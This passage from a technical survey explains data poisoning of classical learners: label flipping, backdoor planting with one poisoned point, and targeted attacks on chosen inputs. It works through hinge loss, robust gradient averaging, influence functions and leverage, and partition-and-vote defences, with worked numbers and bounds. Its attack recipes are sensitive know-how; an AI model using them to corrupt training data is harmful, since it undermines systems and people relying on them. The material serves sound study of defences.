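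The example does not depend on an unusual arrangement of inputs either. According to *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015), minimising hinge loss can fail to find the best classifier even if inputs are spread uniformly over a disc and each label has only a very small chance of being flipped. This chance may vary from one input to another.

The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, is hinge loss without the floor at zero. It is convex, and if the length of θ is limited, random label noise does not change its minimiser. This minimiser points in the direction of the average of yx over the training set, and Long and Servedio show that it can be a bad classifier even on clean data. Suppose that all labels are +1, with a quarter of the points at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 1) and half at (0.05, −0.1). The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly. The average input is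 about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last group a score of about −0.006, so half of the predictions are wrong. The floor at zero prevents a learner from offsetting mistakes on some points with ever larger margins on others.

### When hinge loss holds up

These are worst cases, and support vector machines often cope well with errors in real training data. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) gives conditions that may explain this. Clean points must lie at least a distance γ from the boundary, and when we project them onto any direction, most of them must land close to a sizeable fraction of the others. If the learner misclassifies such a point, many of its neighbours are also misclassified or nearly so, and their combined gradient moves the weights back towards classifying them correctly unless the gradient from the poisoned points outweighs it.

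Under these conditions, hinge loss tolerates a share of arbitrary poison proportional to γ. If the attacker can only flip the labels of existing points, it tolerates a constant share, provided the inputs have a roughly Gaussian distribution and γ is at least a constant times 1/√d. Direction again explains the difference. Freely chosen inputs can all point the same way, so m of them with length 1 can exert a total force of m. Existing inputs point in many directions, so even the worst m for the attacker to relabel exert a total force of only about m/√d, ignoring smaller terms.

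With flipped labels, the learner's error on clean data can be much lower than the share of labels flipped. This is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, which applies to the worst distribution of inputs.

Some learners that use hinge loss can withstand poisoning even when the attacker chooses inputs freely. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, proves that a learner can tolerate a constant rate of malicious noise if the data satisfy a margin condition and certain distributional conditions. The learner first weights each training point to limit the effect of corrupted points, then minimises the weighted hinge loss.

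### Limiting the force of each point

The single-point attack in the last row of the first table looks easy to stop, since a filter could discard such a long input. A defender could also limit how much any one point affects training. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies the second approach for linear regression with squared loss and logistic regression with logistic loss.

In gradient descent, each training point contributes a gradient, a vector that describes how its loss changes with each weight. The average of these vectors determines the next step. Hoang first shows that a single poisoned point can make any chosen model α the minimiser if the point's input may have any length. The attacker adds up the gradients of all the honest points at α and supplies one point whose gradient is the opposite of that sum. The total is then zero, and because the loss is convex, α is a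 minimum. The attacker can therefore choose which model training produces, rather than just break the model as in the worked example.

Hoang then replaces the average with one of two robust alternatives. The clipped mean shortens every gradient above a set length before averaging. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. If there are fewer poisoned points than honest ones, the attacker cannot set the step to an arbitrary vector under either method.

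The attacker can still choose the model. Let D be the number of parameters, H the number of honest points and P the number of poisoned points. Hoang's theorem states that if D ≥ 169H²/P², then for any target model α there is a set of P poisoned points that makes α a stationary point, where the robust gradient is zero and training stops if it arrives there. Solving for P/H gives a poison share of at least 13/√D. The theorem has several further conditions:

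- The distribution of honest inputs looks the same in every direction.
- D is at least 1,024.
- H is at least 6,272·D·ln D.

The conclusion then holds with probability at least 1 − 2/D over the draw of the honest data.

The proof is easiest to follow for the geometric median. We can picture each gradient as pulling the median towards itself with a force of 1. The attacker chooses poisoned points whose gradient at α is zero, so they hold the median at zero with a combined force of up to P. The honest gradients pull it away, but in high dimensions they point in almost random directions and mostly cancel. Hoang shows that their combined force is at most 13H/√D with high probability, so the poisoned points can hold the median at zero if P is at least 13H/√D.

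For linear regression, the attacker can simply draw inputs from a Gaussian distribution and label each with α's prediction. If the clean inputs have the same distribution, a filter that examines only inputs cannot distinguish them from the poisoned ones. The attack does not require long inputs or inputs that all point in one direction.

The constants make the theorem less alarming than its formula suggests. At D = 1,024, the required share is 41%, and there must be at least 45 million honest points. The share falls to 1% only when D reaches 1.69 million, which raises the minimum to about 152 billion honest points. Hoang notes that the proof also gives a version for smaller samples, with a different formula for P. The theorem does not show that training from an ordinary starting point would reach α, and a penalty on the size of the weights can rule out targets that are too long.

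Hoang's experiments suggest that much less poison can do harm, though they use different robust averages. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately, and the trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each weight before averaging. The synthetic experiments use 5,000 honest points, and each model uses only the first d input numbers, which carry most of the signal. As d increases, the test error first falls, because the model can use more information, and then rises, because the attacker has more directions to exploit. It eventually exceeds the error of a model with all weights zero. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned points among 5,002 cause serious damage. The best d gets smaller as the number of poisoned points increases.

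Hoang also trains linear classifiers on random features of MNIST and FashionMNIST, two standard sets of small images with 60,000 training examples each. With the trimmed mean and at most 1% poison, larger models again do very badly under attack.

In all of these experiments, the attacker submits harmful gradients instead of poisoned data. Hoang justifies this for linear and logistic regression by showing that, for any gradient, some data point produces it. But that point may need extremely large input values, and an image has a limited range of pixel values. The image experiments therefore don't show that an attacker could do the same damage with real images.

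## How far can a few training points move a model?

The counting argument applies only to learners that minimise 0-1 loss. A broader argument starts from influence, which is how much a model or its predictions change when someone adds, removes or reweights a training point. Two versions of this argument lead to very different answers.

The first version of the influence argument starts from averages. If we average n numbers between 0 and 1, one more number moves the result by at most about 1/n, and k more move it by at most about k/n. A learner that generalizes well presumably also relies only a little on each training point. So k poisoned points should move it by about k/n, and an attacker who wants a large change needs to poison a constant fraction of the data.

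The second version starts from the number of weights. A model with d weights has d directions to fit, so n clean points provide about n/d points' worth of evidence for each direction. An attacker can match all the clean evidence in one direction by putting n/d points there, which is only 1/d of the number of clean points. A single point may be enough if it is extreme.

The two versions agree when d = 1. With d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, under the second version 100 points can do damage that would take tens of thousands of points under the first.

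### Generalization limits typical points

Stability theory studies the link between influence and generalization. In *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved that stability is necessary and sufficient for learning, even where uniform convergence is not necessary. The stability that generalization requires is an average over typical points, so this result supports the first version less than it seems to.

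A short calculation shows why. Train a model on n points drawn from the clean distribution, and train a second model after replacing point i with a fresh draw. To the second model, point i is just another test point, so its expected loss there is the ordinary test loss. The first model's loss on point i is part of its training loss. Averaging over all i gives

expected test loss − expected training loss = average over i of (expected loss on point i after replacing it − expected loss on point i when training on it).

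A small gap between training and test loss therefore means that, on average, a training point has little effect on the model's loss at that same point. The equation does not cover points that the clean distribution never produces, or the effect of changing several points at once.

Any learner that generalizes well can be modified to reverse all its predictions if the training set contains a certain input x₀. If x₀ never occurs in clean data, the modified learner generalizes exactly as well as the original, but one poisoned point ruins its accuracy. If the rule instead requires two copies of x₀, an attacker has to add two points to trigger it. This example is contrived, but ordinary least squares is similarly vulnerable to a single point, because one distant point can pull the whole fit towards it.

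Even for typical points, 1/n can be too low an estimate. In least squares with d weights and label noise of variance 1, the expected training loss is about 1 − d/n and the expected test loss is about 1 + d/n. By the equation above, training on a point lowers the squared loss at that point by about 2d/n on average. For d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the reduction is about 0.02, or 2,000 times 1/n.

### Uniform stability and its price

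The first version would hold if no training point, however badly chosen, could change any prediction by more than about 1/n, a property called uniform stability. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) derived generalization bounds from notions of stability and applied them to learners that penalise large weights, including support vector machines. For a learner that minimises average hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* gives a stability of R²/(λn), where R is the maximum length of an input.

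The bound extends to groups of poisoned points. Without poison, the gradients of the clean points and the penalty cancel out at the chosen θ. Each poisoned point adds a gradient of length at most R/n. The penalty resists with a gradient that grows by λ for every unit that θ moves, and because hinge loss is convex, the clean points can only add to this resistance. So k poisoned points move θ by at most kR/(λn) and change the score of any input of length up to R by at most kR²/(λn), or εR²/λ. This is the k/n rule of the first version, multiplied by R²/λ.

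The guarantee requires three things:

- a loss whose slope has a limit, which rules out squared loss unless predictions and labels are bounded
- a maximum length for poisoned inputs as well as clean ones
- a penalty λ that does not shrink towards zero as n grows

The penalty also shrinks the clean model's scores, which makes its predictions easier to reverse. The example from the last section, where the clean inputs are 1,000 unit vectors, shows how these effects can cancel. If λ is 1/d or more, each weight of the clean model has size 1/(λd). With λ = 0.001, every clean score has size 1, and a poison share of 0.001 can change a score by at most 1. With λ = 1, the same share can change a score by at most 0.001, but every clean score also has size 0.001. In both cases, the attacker needs a share of about 1/d to reverse the prediction on one of the 1,000 inputs. Adding slightly more than 100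 copies of that input with the wrong label is enough.

To reverse all 1,000 predictions, the attacker has to move θ farther by a factor of √d, so the required share is at least 1/√d. The attack in that example used 3,163 points of length 1, which matches this bound. A stronger penalty would not have raised the number. If all the clean inputs lay along a single line, their combined pull would be much stronger, and the same calculation would give a constant share. So uniform stability can support the first version only when the clean scores are large compared with R²/λ.

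The 0-1 minimiser is not uniformly stable. If two classifiers make the same number of mistakes on the clean data, one poisoned point can switch the minimiser from one to the other and change the predictions on many inputs. The counting argument still holds, because both classifiers do well on clean data.

### Sharing out the leverage

Least squares lets us test the second version exactly. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The leverage of point i is

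hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ,

which is how much the prediction at xᵢ rises when the label yᵢ rises by 1. The leverages of all the points add up to d, because their sum is the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, the d × d identity matrix. The average leverage is therefore d/n, or 1% for d = 1,000 and n = 100,000.

Suppose the clean inputs are isotropic (spread equally in all directions) and the square of each coordinate averages 1. A typical input then has length √d ≈ 31.6, and XᵀX is close to n times the identity matrix. The attacker adds k copies of an input x of length L, all with the same label. Let r be the distance between this label and the clean model's prediction at x.

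Moving the prediction at x by t adds at least nt²/L² to the total squared loss on the clean points, while the poisoned points have a remaining loss of k(r − t)². The sum is smallest at

t = r · kL²/(n + kL²).

The poisoned points move the prediction at x a fraction kL²/(n + kL²) of the way from the clean model's prediction to the poisoned label. This fraction is their joint leverage. For copies of typical length, it equals kd/(n + kd), which reaches one half at k = n/d.

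Only the product kL² matters, so one point that is m times as long as a typical point has the same leverage as m² typical copies:

| Copies of typical length | Length of one equivalent point, as a multiple of typical length | Joint leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 100 (n/d) | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

A single point of length √n ≈ 316, ten times the typical length, therefore influences the model along its own direction as much as all 100,000 clean points together. This length grows with n, so more clean data helps against a single point if the defender limits input length.

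The shift t is the leverage multiplied by r, so the attacker can also increase t by choosing an extreme label. In regression without a limit on labels, the attacker can use one input of typical length to move the prediction at that input by any amount, even though its leverage is only 1%. The attacker can't do this when labels must be +1 or −1.

An attacker needs more than high leverage in one direction to cause a high average error. If x has typical length, the prediction on a fresh clean input typically changes by only 1/√d, or about 3%, of the change at x. The attacker has to choose a direction that matters to the model, such as the direction of the true weights in the last section's squared-loss example.

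An attacker with points of typical length would need n/d points for each of the d directions, or n points in total, to get half of the leverage in every direction. So the first version is right about an attacker who wants to match the clean data everywhere. But the clean model and the model the attacker wants differ by a single vector, so one direction can be enough. The second version is right about the weakness for least squares, though the damage depends on the direction, the label and the loss used to score the predictions.

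If the defender limits each point's gradient, the share of poisoned points that lets an attacker choose the whole model is a multiple of 1/√d rather than 1/d, by Hoang's theorem on robust averages.

### Influence functions

For other smooth losses, influence functions estimate the effect of a point without retraining the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Let g be the gradient of the loss at a training point z, let g_test be the gradient at a test point, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Adding one copy of z changes the test loss by about

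−(1/n) · g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g.

The gradient g measures how hard the new point pulls on each weight. In logistic regression, this pull is close to zero for a point the model already classifies confidently and correctly, and largest for a point it gets badly wrong. Koh and Liang point out that this lets outliers dominate the weights.

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ turns the pull into a change in the weights. Koh and Liang describe H as the resistance of the other training points. If moving the weights in some direction would barely increase the loss on those points, even a weak pull that way moves the model far.

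Finally, g_test measures how much this movement matters for the test point. A poisoned point can shift the weights a long way in a direction that leaves the model's output on a particular test input unchanged.

H⁻¹ and g can be large enough to cancel the factor 1/n, so that factor does not by itself support the first version. In the isotropic least-squares example, H is close to the identity matrix, so the formula predicts that a point of length L moves its own prediction by about rL²/n. This shift is about rd/n when L = √d, and about r, regardless of n, when L = √n.

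Resistance can also be low when the model fits the clean data well. In logistic regression, a training point contributes to H in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of either label. This factor is 0.25 for a point on the decision boundary and about 0.007 for a point with a margin of 5, so a confident model may resist poisoning less than an uncertain one.

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 of MNIST's images of handwritten digits. They took a test image that the model misclassified, picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimated and actual changes in the test loss matched closely.

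In a second experiment, the model distinguished 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without H⁻¹ the formula counts every training image of a 7 as helping the model recognise a test image of a 7. The full formula shows that some 7s make the test image harder to classify, because the model treats them as very different from it. So a correctly labelled point can increase the loss on another input from the same class.

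For these losses, the number of weights can be a poor measure of the total influence shared among the training points. Fisher, Liu and colleagues, in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, use an effective dimension, the trace of H⁻¹G, where G is the covariance of the gradients at the best model. This is the average of gᵀH⁻¹g over the clean distribution, a squared measure of how strongly a typical point moves the weights. It equals the number of weights if the learner uses maximum likelihood and the model describes the data correctly. Otherwise it can be much smaller or larger. The effective dimension is again an average over typical points, and an attacker need not choose typical points.

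### Groups of points

The influence formula is a first-order estimate that assumes the weight on a point changes by an infinitesimal amount. It treats the gradient g and the Hessian H as fixed, but a large group of poisoned points changes both. As the model starts to fit the poisoned points, g shrinks, and those points add their own curvature to H.

In the isotropic example, we can compare the estimate with the exact answer. The table gives the shift in the prediction at x as a fraction of r, for k copies of typical length. The last column gives the estimated effect of removing all the copies, using g and H from the poisoned model.

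| Copies k | Actual shift | Estimate from the clean model | Estimated effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 10 | 0.08 |

The estimate is accurate for one point. For 1,000 copies, an attacker who starts from the clean model would overestimate the shift by a factor of 11, and a defender who starts from the poisoned model would underestimate it by the same factor. The defender's estimate is no larger for 1,000 copies than for 10, because the poisoned model already fits the 1,000 copies well, which makes their gradients small.

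Checking one point at a time is even less informative. With 100 copies in the training set, removing one moves the prediction at x by only 0.0025r because the other 99 remain, while removing all of them moves it by 0.5r. Finding no influential single point therefore does not rule out an influential group.

Searching for the worst group directly takes too long, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with n. Fisher and colleagues analyse a shortcut that adds up the first-order influences of the individual points and selects the group with the largest total. This turns the search into a sorting problem, but it cannot account for points that mask one another, such as the copies of x.

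First-order estimates can still help an attacker choose what to change. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues used them to make small edits to 0.2% of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and found that this could compete with inserting explicit poisoned examples.

The estimate fails for another reason with hinge loss. The loss has a kink and its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so the derivative at a poison share of zero does not predict the sudden reversal in the last section's example.

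### One point in an unused direction

A poisoned point can move a model far without being unusually long if the clean data do not constrain the model in that point's direction. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, use this to plant a backdoor in a linear model with one poisoned point. Their "one-poison hypothesis" is that an attacker with limited knowledge can do this to any machine-learning model, with almost certain success and no significant harm to its ordinary performance. They prove versions of it for linear regression with squared loss and linear classification with hinge loss, both with a penalty on the size of the weights.

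The attacker chooses a direction u. They need to know the number of clean points, n, and the mean μ and standard deviation s of the sum of the lengths of the clean inputs' projections onto u, but not the training points themselves. They then add one point of length η in direction u, with label 1.

For regression, the proof shows that the trained model must predict at least 1 − φ at the poisoned point, where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses. Suppose that the prediction is lower. The poisoned point then pulls it upwards with a force of at least Cη²φ, where C sets the weight of the training losses relative to the penalty. If labels and predictions lie between −K and K, the clean points resist with a force of at most 2CKSη, where S is an upper limit on their total magnitude along u. The penalty contributes at most 1 − φ. Since the poison's force grows with η² and the resistance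 only with η, a long enough point always wins, and a model with the lower prediction cannot be the minimiser. The required length is

η > [2KS + √((2KS)² + 4φ(1 − φ)/C)] / (2φ).

By Chebyshev's inequality, S = μ + s/√δ is a valid limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper has s² instead of s, which makes the limit too small when s is less than 1.

For isotropic data, this length is very large. With n = 100,000, K = 1 and Gaussian inputs, S is about 80,000, so the proof guarantees a prediction of at least 0.5 only at a length of about 320,000. The leverage calculation puts the halfway point at a length of 316. The proof's figure is higher because it covers the worst case, in which every clean point counteracts the poisoning as strongly as possible.

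If the clean data have no component along u, S is zero and the required length falls to √((1 − φ)/(φC)). With C = 1, a point of length 1 is enough for a prediction of 0.5, and a point of length 3 is enough for 0.9, however many clean points there are. A filter on input length might not remove either point.

In that case, the poison also has no effect on clean performance. We can split the weights into a part along u and a part perpendicular to it. The clean losses depend only on the perpendicular part, the poison's loss depends only on the part along u, and the penalty is the sum of a term for each part. The learner therefore solves two separate problems, and the poison doesn't change its solution to the clean one.

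For other directions, Peinemann and colleagues bound the model's expected error on clean inputs by its expected error on the poisoned mixture, divided by 1 − 1/n, plus a small term. This bound closely resembles the one for testing on contaminated data, and it helps only if the learner does well on the mixture. A learner that one extreme point can ruin, as in the hinge-loss example, may do badly on it. The attacker avoids such damage by choosing a direction in which the clean inputs have almost no component.

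The experiments use four datasets, each split in half for training and testing, and average the results over five random splits. For each dataset, Peinemann and colleagues chose the direction in which the data varies least and added one point in that direction, with length 1 for the regression datasets and 10 for the classification datasets. In the table, the results for triggered inputs measure agreement with the attacker's label.

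| Dataset and measure | Clean inputs, clean model | Clean inputs, poisoned model | Triggered inputs, clean model | Triggered inputs, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons, mean squared error | 0.165 | 0.166 | 3.852 | 0.000 |
| Spambase, accuracy | 82.9% | 81.8% | 18.3% | 100% |
| Phishing, accuracy | 92.5% | 92.4% | 0.02% | 100% |

The backdoor also worked on every triggered test input in Abalone, a regression dataset about the age of shellfish. Its variance in the chosen direction is 0.0001. With about 2,000 Gaussian training points, S would be at least 16, so the theorem would require a length of more than 32, but the experiment used a length of 1.

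Leverage explains why this was enough. Ignoring the penalty, one point of length L in a direction with variance v has leverage L²/(nv + L²). For Abalone, this is 1/(0.2 + 1), or about 83%. The theorem gives a length that guarantees success, but much shorter points can succeed on real data.

The attack also depends on what the attacker can do after training. In the regression proof, the attacker adds a trigger along u to a test input and uses the trained model's predictions to scale it so that the model predicts exactly 1. If the model predicts 0.5 at the poisoned point and −1 on the original input, the trigger has to be four times as long as the poisoned point. If the prediction at the poisoned point were smaller, the trigger would have to be longer. The theorem doesn't limit the trigger's length, so a system that checks its inputs could block some triggers even if the model had been trained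 on the poisoned point.

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training point can affect the result, would protect against single points more directly. Peinemann and colleagues consider it promising but point out that it greatly reduces accuracy or speed.

An attacker who cannot alter the test input gains nothing by moving the model along a direction in which clean data have no component, because the poisoned and clean models give the same answer on every unaltered input.

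## How many poisoned points does it take to change the answer on one chosen input?

An attacker who wants to change the answer on an unaltered input has to overcome the clean examples that resemble it, and there may be few of them. Suppose inputs fall into d equally common kinds, and knowing the label of one kind doesn't help predict the label of another. Each kind then has only n/d of the n clean examples. Slightly more than n/d mislabelled copies outnumber them, so a poison share of about 1/d is enough to change the answer, even if the learner minimises 0-1 loss.

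### Outvoting the clean examples

In the example with 1,000 unit vectors, each input has 100 clean copies. Suppose the attacker adds 101 copies of one of these inputs with the wrong label. The 0-1 minimiser has to get either the 100 clean copies or the 101 poisoned ones wrong, and it gets the clean ones wrong because there are fewer of them. Its answers on the other 999 inputs stay the same, and its average error rises from 0 to 0.1%.

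The guarantee on average error allows this much damage. The attacker does better here because they know the test input before they add the 101 points. They can aim all of them at that input and will succeed whichever input it is. If they had to add the points before the test input was drawn, they could reverse only one answer in 1,000. Reversing all 1,000 answers at once would still take 101,000 points.

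A better learner would not help much, because with exactly 100 mislabelled copies the attacker recreates the tie from Kearns and Li's proof, and every learner has to guess. An attacker who knows the test input has to create this tie for only one small group of inputs.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) studies a general version of this game. A training set of n clean points and one test example come from the same distribution. The attacker sees both and can replace up to εn of the training points, so ε is now the largest share they can replace. The learner's error under attack is the probability that the attacker can force a wrong answer on the test input. The test input is random because no learner can be right about every possible input, even without an attack.

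As we saw with flipped labels, replacing points is up to about twice as powerful as adding them.

### The 0-1 minimiser can fall to a single point

If the training set contains no copy of the target, the attacker may not need to outnumber any clean points. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a three-dimensional dataset. Half of the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1 at height z = 1 and have positive labels. The other half lie on a circle of the same radius at z = −1 and have negative labels. The plane z = 0 separates the two classes perfectly.

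Let the target lie on the upper circle at angle φ₀. A linear classifier with weights (−a cos φ₀, −a sin φ₀, 1), where a is slightly more than 1, gives an upper point at angle φ the score 1 − a cos(φ − φ₀). This score is negative only on a short arc around the target. On the lower circle, the classifier is wrong only in a short arc on the opposite side. If a is close enough to 1, neither arc contains clean training points.

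The attacker can therefore add one copy of the target with a negative label. The tilted classifier makes no mistakes on the combined training set, so every 0-1 minimiser must also make none, which means it misclassifies the target. One poisoned point is enough however large n is, although average error increases very little when n is large.

The same learner is much safer if a wrong answer on the target would require many other wrong answers. Gao and colleagues show this for linear classifiers when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. If the target makes an angle θ with the true boundary, a classifier that gets it wrong must be tilted by at least θ, so it disagrees with the true classifier on at least θ/π of all inputs. Replacing one training point can remove one mistake from the tilted classifier and add one to the true classifier, so the attacker has to replace about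 θ/(2π) of the training set.

In high dimensions, most points on a sphere lie close to any given boundary, at an angle θ of about 1/√d. For d = 1,000, this angle is 0.032, and the attacker has to replace about 0.5% of the training set, five times 1/d. The argument holds only if the sampling error √(d/n) is much smaller than θ, which requires n to be far above d², or a million in this case. Gao and colleagues also prove a converse, that an attacker who flips a share of labels of order 1/√d can fool, on most inputs, any learner that outputs a linear classifier and is accurate on clean data.

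### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In less favourable cases, a learner can defend against poisoning by splitting the training set into blocks, training a separate classifier on each and taking a majority vote. Each poisoned point falls into one block, so it can change at most one vote. The blocks must be large enough to train accurate classifiers but small enough to provide enough votes.

Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if some classifier in the class is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error under attack is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension.

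Their learner uses blocks of about 1/(7ε) points, which gives about 7εn blocks. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker can replace εn points, so they can spoil about one seventh of the blocks. The proof rounds this up to one sixth.
2. A suitable learner that trains on m clean points has an expected error of at most d/(m + 1), so each unspoiled classifier is wrong with probability at most 7εd. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least one sixth of the votes would be wrong without any attack is at most 6 × 7εd = 42εd.
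3. Otherwise, fewer than one sixth of the votes are wrong to begin with, and the attacker can change at most another sixth. The majority is still right.

For example, let d = 1,000 and n = 10 million, and suppose the attacker can replace 10 points. The learner trains 70 classifiers on about 143,000 points each. Each classifier has an error of at most 0.7%, and the learner's error under attack is at most 4.2%. With only 100,000 clean points, the bound exceeds 100% at three replaced points.

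For linear classifiers, the base learner can be a support vector machine constrained to make no training mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues cite a classical result that its error on separable data satisfies the same d/(m + 1) bound. The unspoiled blocks are separable, so training on them is easy, and it doesn't matter what the learner does with the others. Voting therefore avoids the NP-hard problem of minimising training mistakes.

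The vote also shows how secure each answer is. If 60 of the 70 classifiers agree, an attacker has to change 25 votes to produce a tie, so replacing 24 or fewer points cannot change the answer. This certificate covers only the stability of the answer, which may still be wrong.

A majority vote of linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. Hanneke and colleagues give a version that outputs a single linear classifier with an error of order d³ε. When they wrote, it was an open question whether the cube is necessary.

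### Why no learner can do much better

The matching lower bound uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One of them is very common, and each of the others has probability ε/2. All the labels are random, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others.

A rare input appears εn/2 times in the training set on average. With probability at least one half, it appears at most εn times, so the attacker can overwrite the labels on all of its copies, leaving no clean evidence about its label. The rare inputs together make up about εd/2 of the distribution, so the attacker can make any learner err on a share of test inputs of order εd. Hanneke and colleagues prove a lower bound of εd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

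The constants 42 and 1/32 differ by a factor of more than 1,300. In the example with 10 million clean points and 10 replaced ones, the theorems place the best possible worst-case error between 0.003% and 4.2%. They show how the error grows with d and ε but do not give a usable estimate of how many points an attacker needs.

### Robustness costs accuracy

Gao and colleagues proved that learning is still possible when the attacker's budget b grows with the training set size n, as long as b/n tends to zero. Their basic learner uses √(bn) blocks of √(n/b) points each. As n grows, the blocks get larger, so the voters become more accurate, and the share of blocks that the attacker can spoil, at most √(b/n), tends to zero. With n = 1 trillion and b = 1 million, there would be a billion blocks of 1,000 points, and the attacker could spoil at most 0.1% of them.

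A budget proportional to n has a very different effect. Gao and colleagues return to the two circles and let the attacker replace any fixed share β of the data, however small. The attacker flips all labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. The poisoned data look exactly like a clean sample from a distribution whose true boundary is tilted. A learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate on every separable dataset must learn this tilted boundary, so it gets the target wrong. With enough data, the error under attack comes arbitrarily close to 100%.

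This result is compatible with the bound of Hanneke and colleagues, because Gao and colleagues' theorem covers only learners whose error on clean data tends to zero. Linear classifiers through the origin in three dimensions have VC dimension 3, so for β = 0.001 the bound limits the voting learner's error to 42 × 0.001 × 3 = 12.6%. But when ε is fixed, the theorem doesn't cover this learner, since its blocks contain about 143 points each, whether n is a million or a billion. Classifiers trained on so few points are too coarse to pick up such a short arc, which protects them from the attack but also limits their accuracy on clean data.

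Gao and colleagues also attacked several kinds of models trained on real data. Models with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers suggest models that memorise their training data may be easier to mislead about one particular input. Neither penalising large weights nor randomly dropping inputs during training helped.

### When no classifier is perfect

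Noisy labels make targeted attacks easier. Suppose, for example, there is only one input and a fair coin decides its label each time. The learner sees 10,000 tosses and has to predict another one. Without an attack, any prediction has a 50% chance of being wrong.

Now suppose the attacker sees the toss the learner has to predict and can change 100 of the 10,000 training tosses. If the learner predicts whichever side came up more often, the attacker only has to reverse the majority. The number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so the attacker can nearly always do this, and the learner's error rises from 50% to about 98%. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for any deterministic learner, there are data on which an attacker with a small budget can raise the error to about twice that of the best classifier.

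A learner that makes random choices can avoid this. Suppose it draws 100 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority. On average, the attacker changed only one of these, and one toss rarely decides the majority of 100. The learner's error under this attack is about 58%.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lowest achievable excess error, the error above that of the best classifier in the class, is of order √(dε), up to a logarithmic factor. In the coin example, d = 1 and ε = 0.01, so √(dε) is 0.1, close to the actual excess of 0.08.

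Their lower bound for one coin considers how a learner responds as the coin's probability of heads changes. A good learner should nearly always predict tails when that probability is 1/2 − √ε and heads when it is 1/2 + √ε. The learner's chance of predicting heads therefore has to rise by a constant amount over an interval of length 2√ε. This interval contains about 1/√ε pieces of length 2ε, so the learner's chance of predicting heads rises by about √ε or more across at least one piece. An attacker who can change a share ε of the tosses can make a coin in the middle of that piece look like one at either end.

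For VC dimension d, the proof uses d coins, each with about n/d tosses. An attacker who knows which coin the test will use can make all εn changes to that coin's tosses. This changes a fraction dε of them, which gives an excess error of order √(dε). The proof draws the coins' biases independently at random so that the learner can't infer one coin's bias from the others.

Chornomaz and colleagues prove the upper bound with a learner that picks a classifier h at random with probability proportional to exp(−t·L(h)), where L(h) is the share of training examples h gets wrong. Replacing a share ε of the data changes each L(h) by at most ε, so the probability of picking any classifier changes by a factor of at most e^(2tε). Raising t favours accurate classifiers but makes the choice less stable. If the class is infinite, the learner first uses a small random sample to build a finite list of candidates.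 The guarantee can hold even against an attacker who sees the learner's random numbers in advance, because the distribution of the data is fixed before the learner draws them.

To raise the error by α, an attacker needs to control about α/d of the points if a perfect classifier exists, but only about α²/d if none does, ignoring constants and logarithms. For α = 0.1, d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, that is 10 points in the first case and one in the second. The proven upper bound, 36√(εd)·log(e/(εd)), is far from practical, because for d = 1,000 it falls below 100% only when the attacker controls at most about four points in a billion.

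### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

VC dimension is a property of a whole class of classifiers, so it gives little information about any particular input. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) replaces it with the amount of clean data needed to get one input right. Let m be the smallest number of clean points from which some learner predicts the right label for that input with a fixed high probability. According to the conjecture, no learner trained on n points can tolerate more than about n/m poisoned ones, and an attacker who can insert and remove about that many can reduce any learner to guessing.

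The reasoning is that if n/m of the n points are poisoned, a random draw of m points contains one poisoned point on average, so a learner cannot reliably collect the m clean points it needs.

Wang and colleagues analyse three settings, each with a condition that the learner must actually learn from its data, which excludes learners that always give the same answer:

- Memorisation: each of a finite number of inputs has its own unrelated label. The learner needs about as many clean points as there are inputs. This is the case of d equally common kinds.
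- Matching groups to labels: the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs about k clean points, and a poison share of about 1/k defeats it.
- Gaussian classes: each of k classes forms a round cloud around an unknown centre. Let Δ measure how much closer the chosen input is to the nearest centre than to the next one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner needs at least about k/Δ clean points, and a share of about Δ/k defeats it.

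In the Gaussian setting, k/Δ is a lower limit on the clean data needed. If the learner needs more, the conjecture implies that even less poison would be enough, but this result does not establish that.

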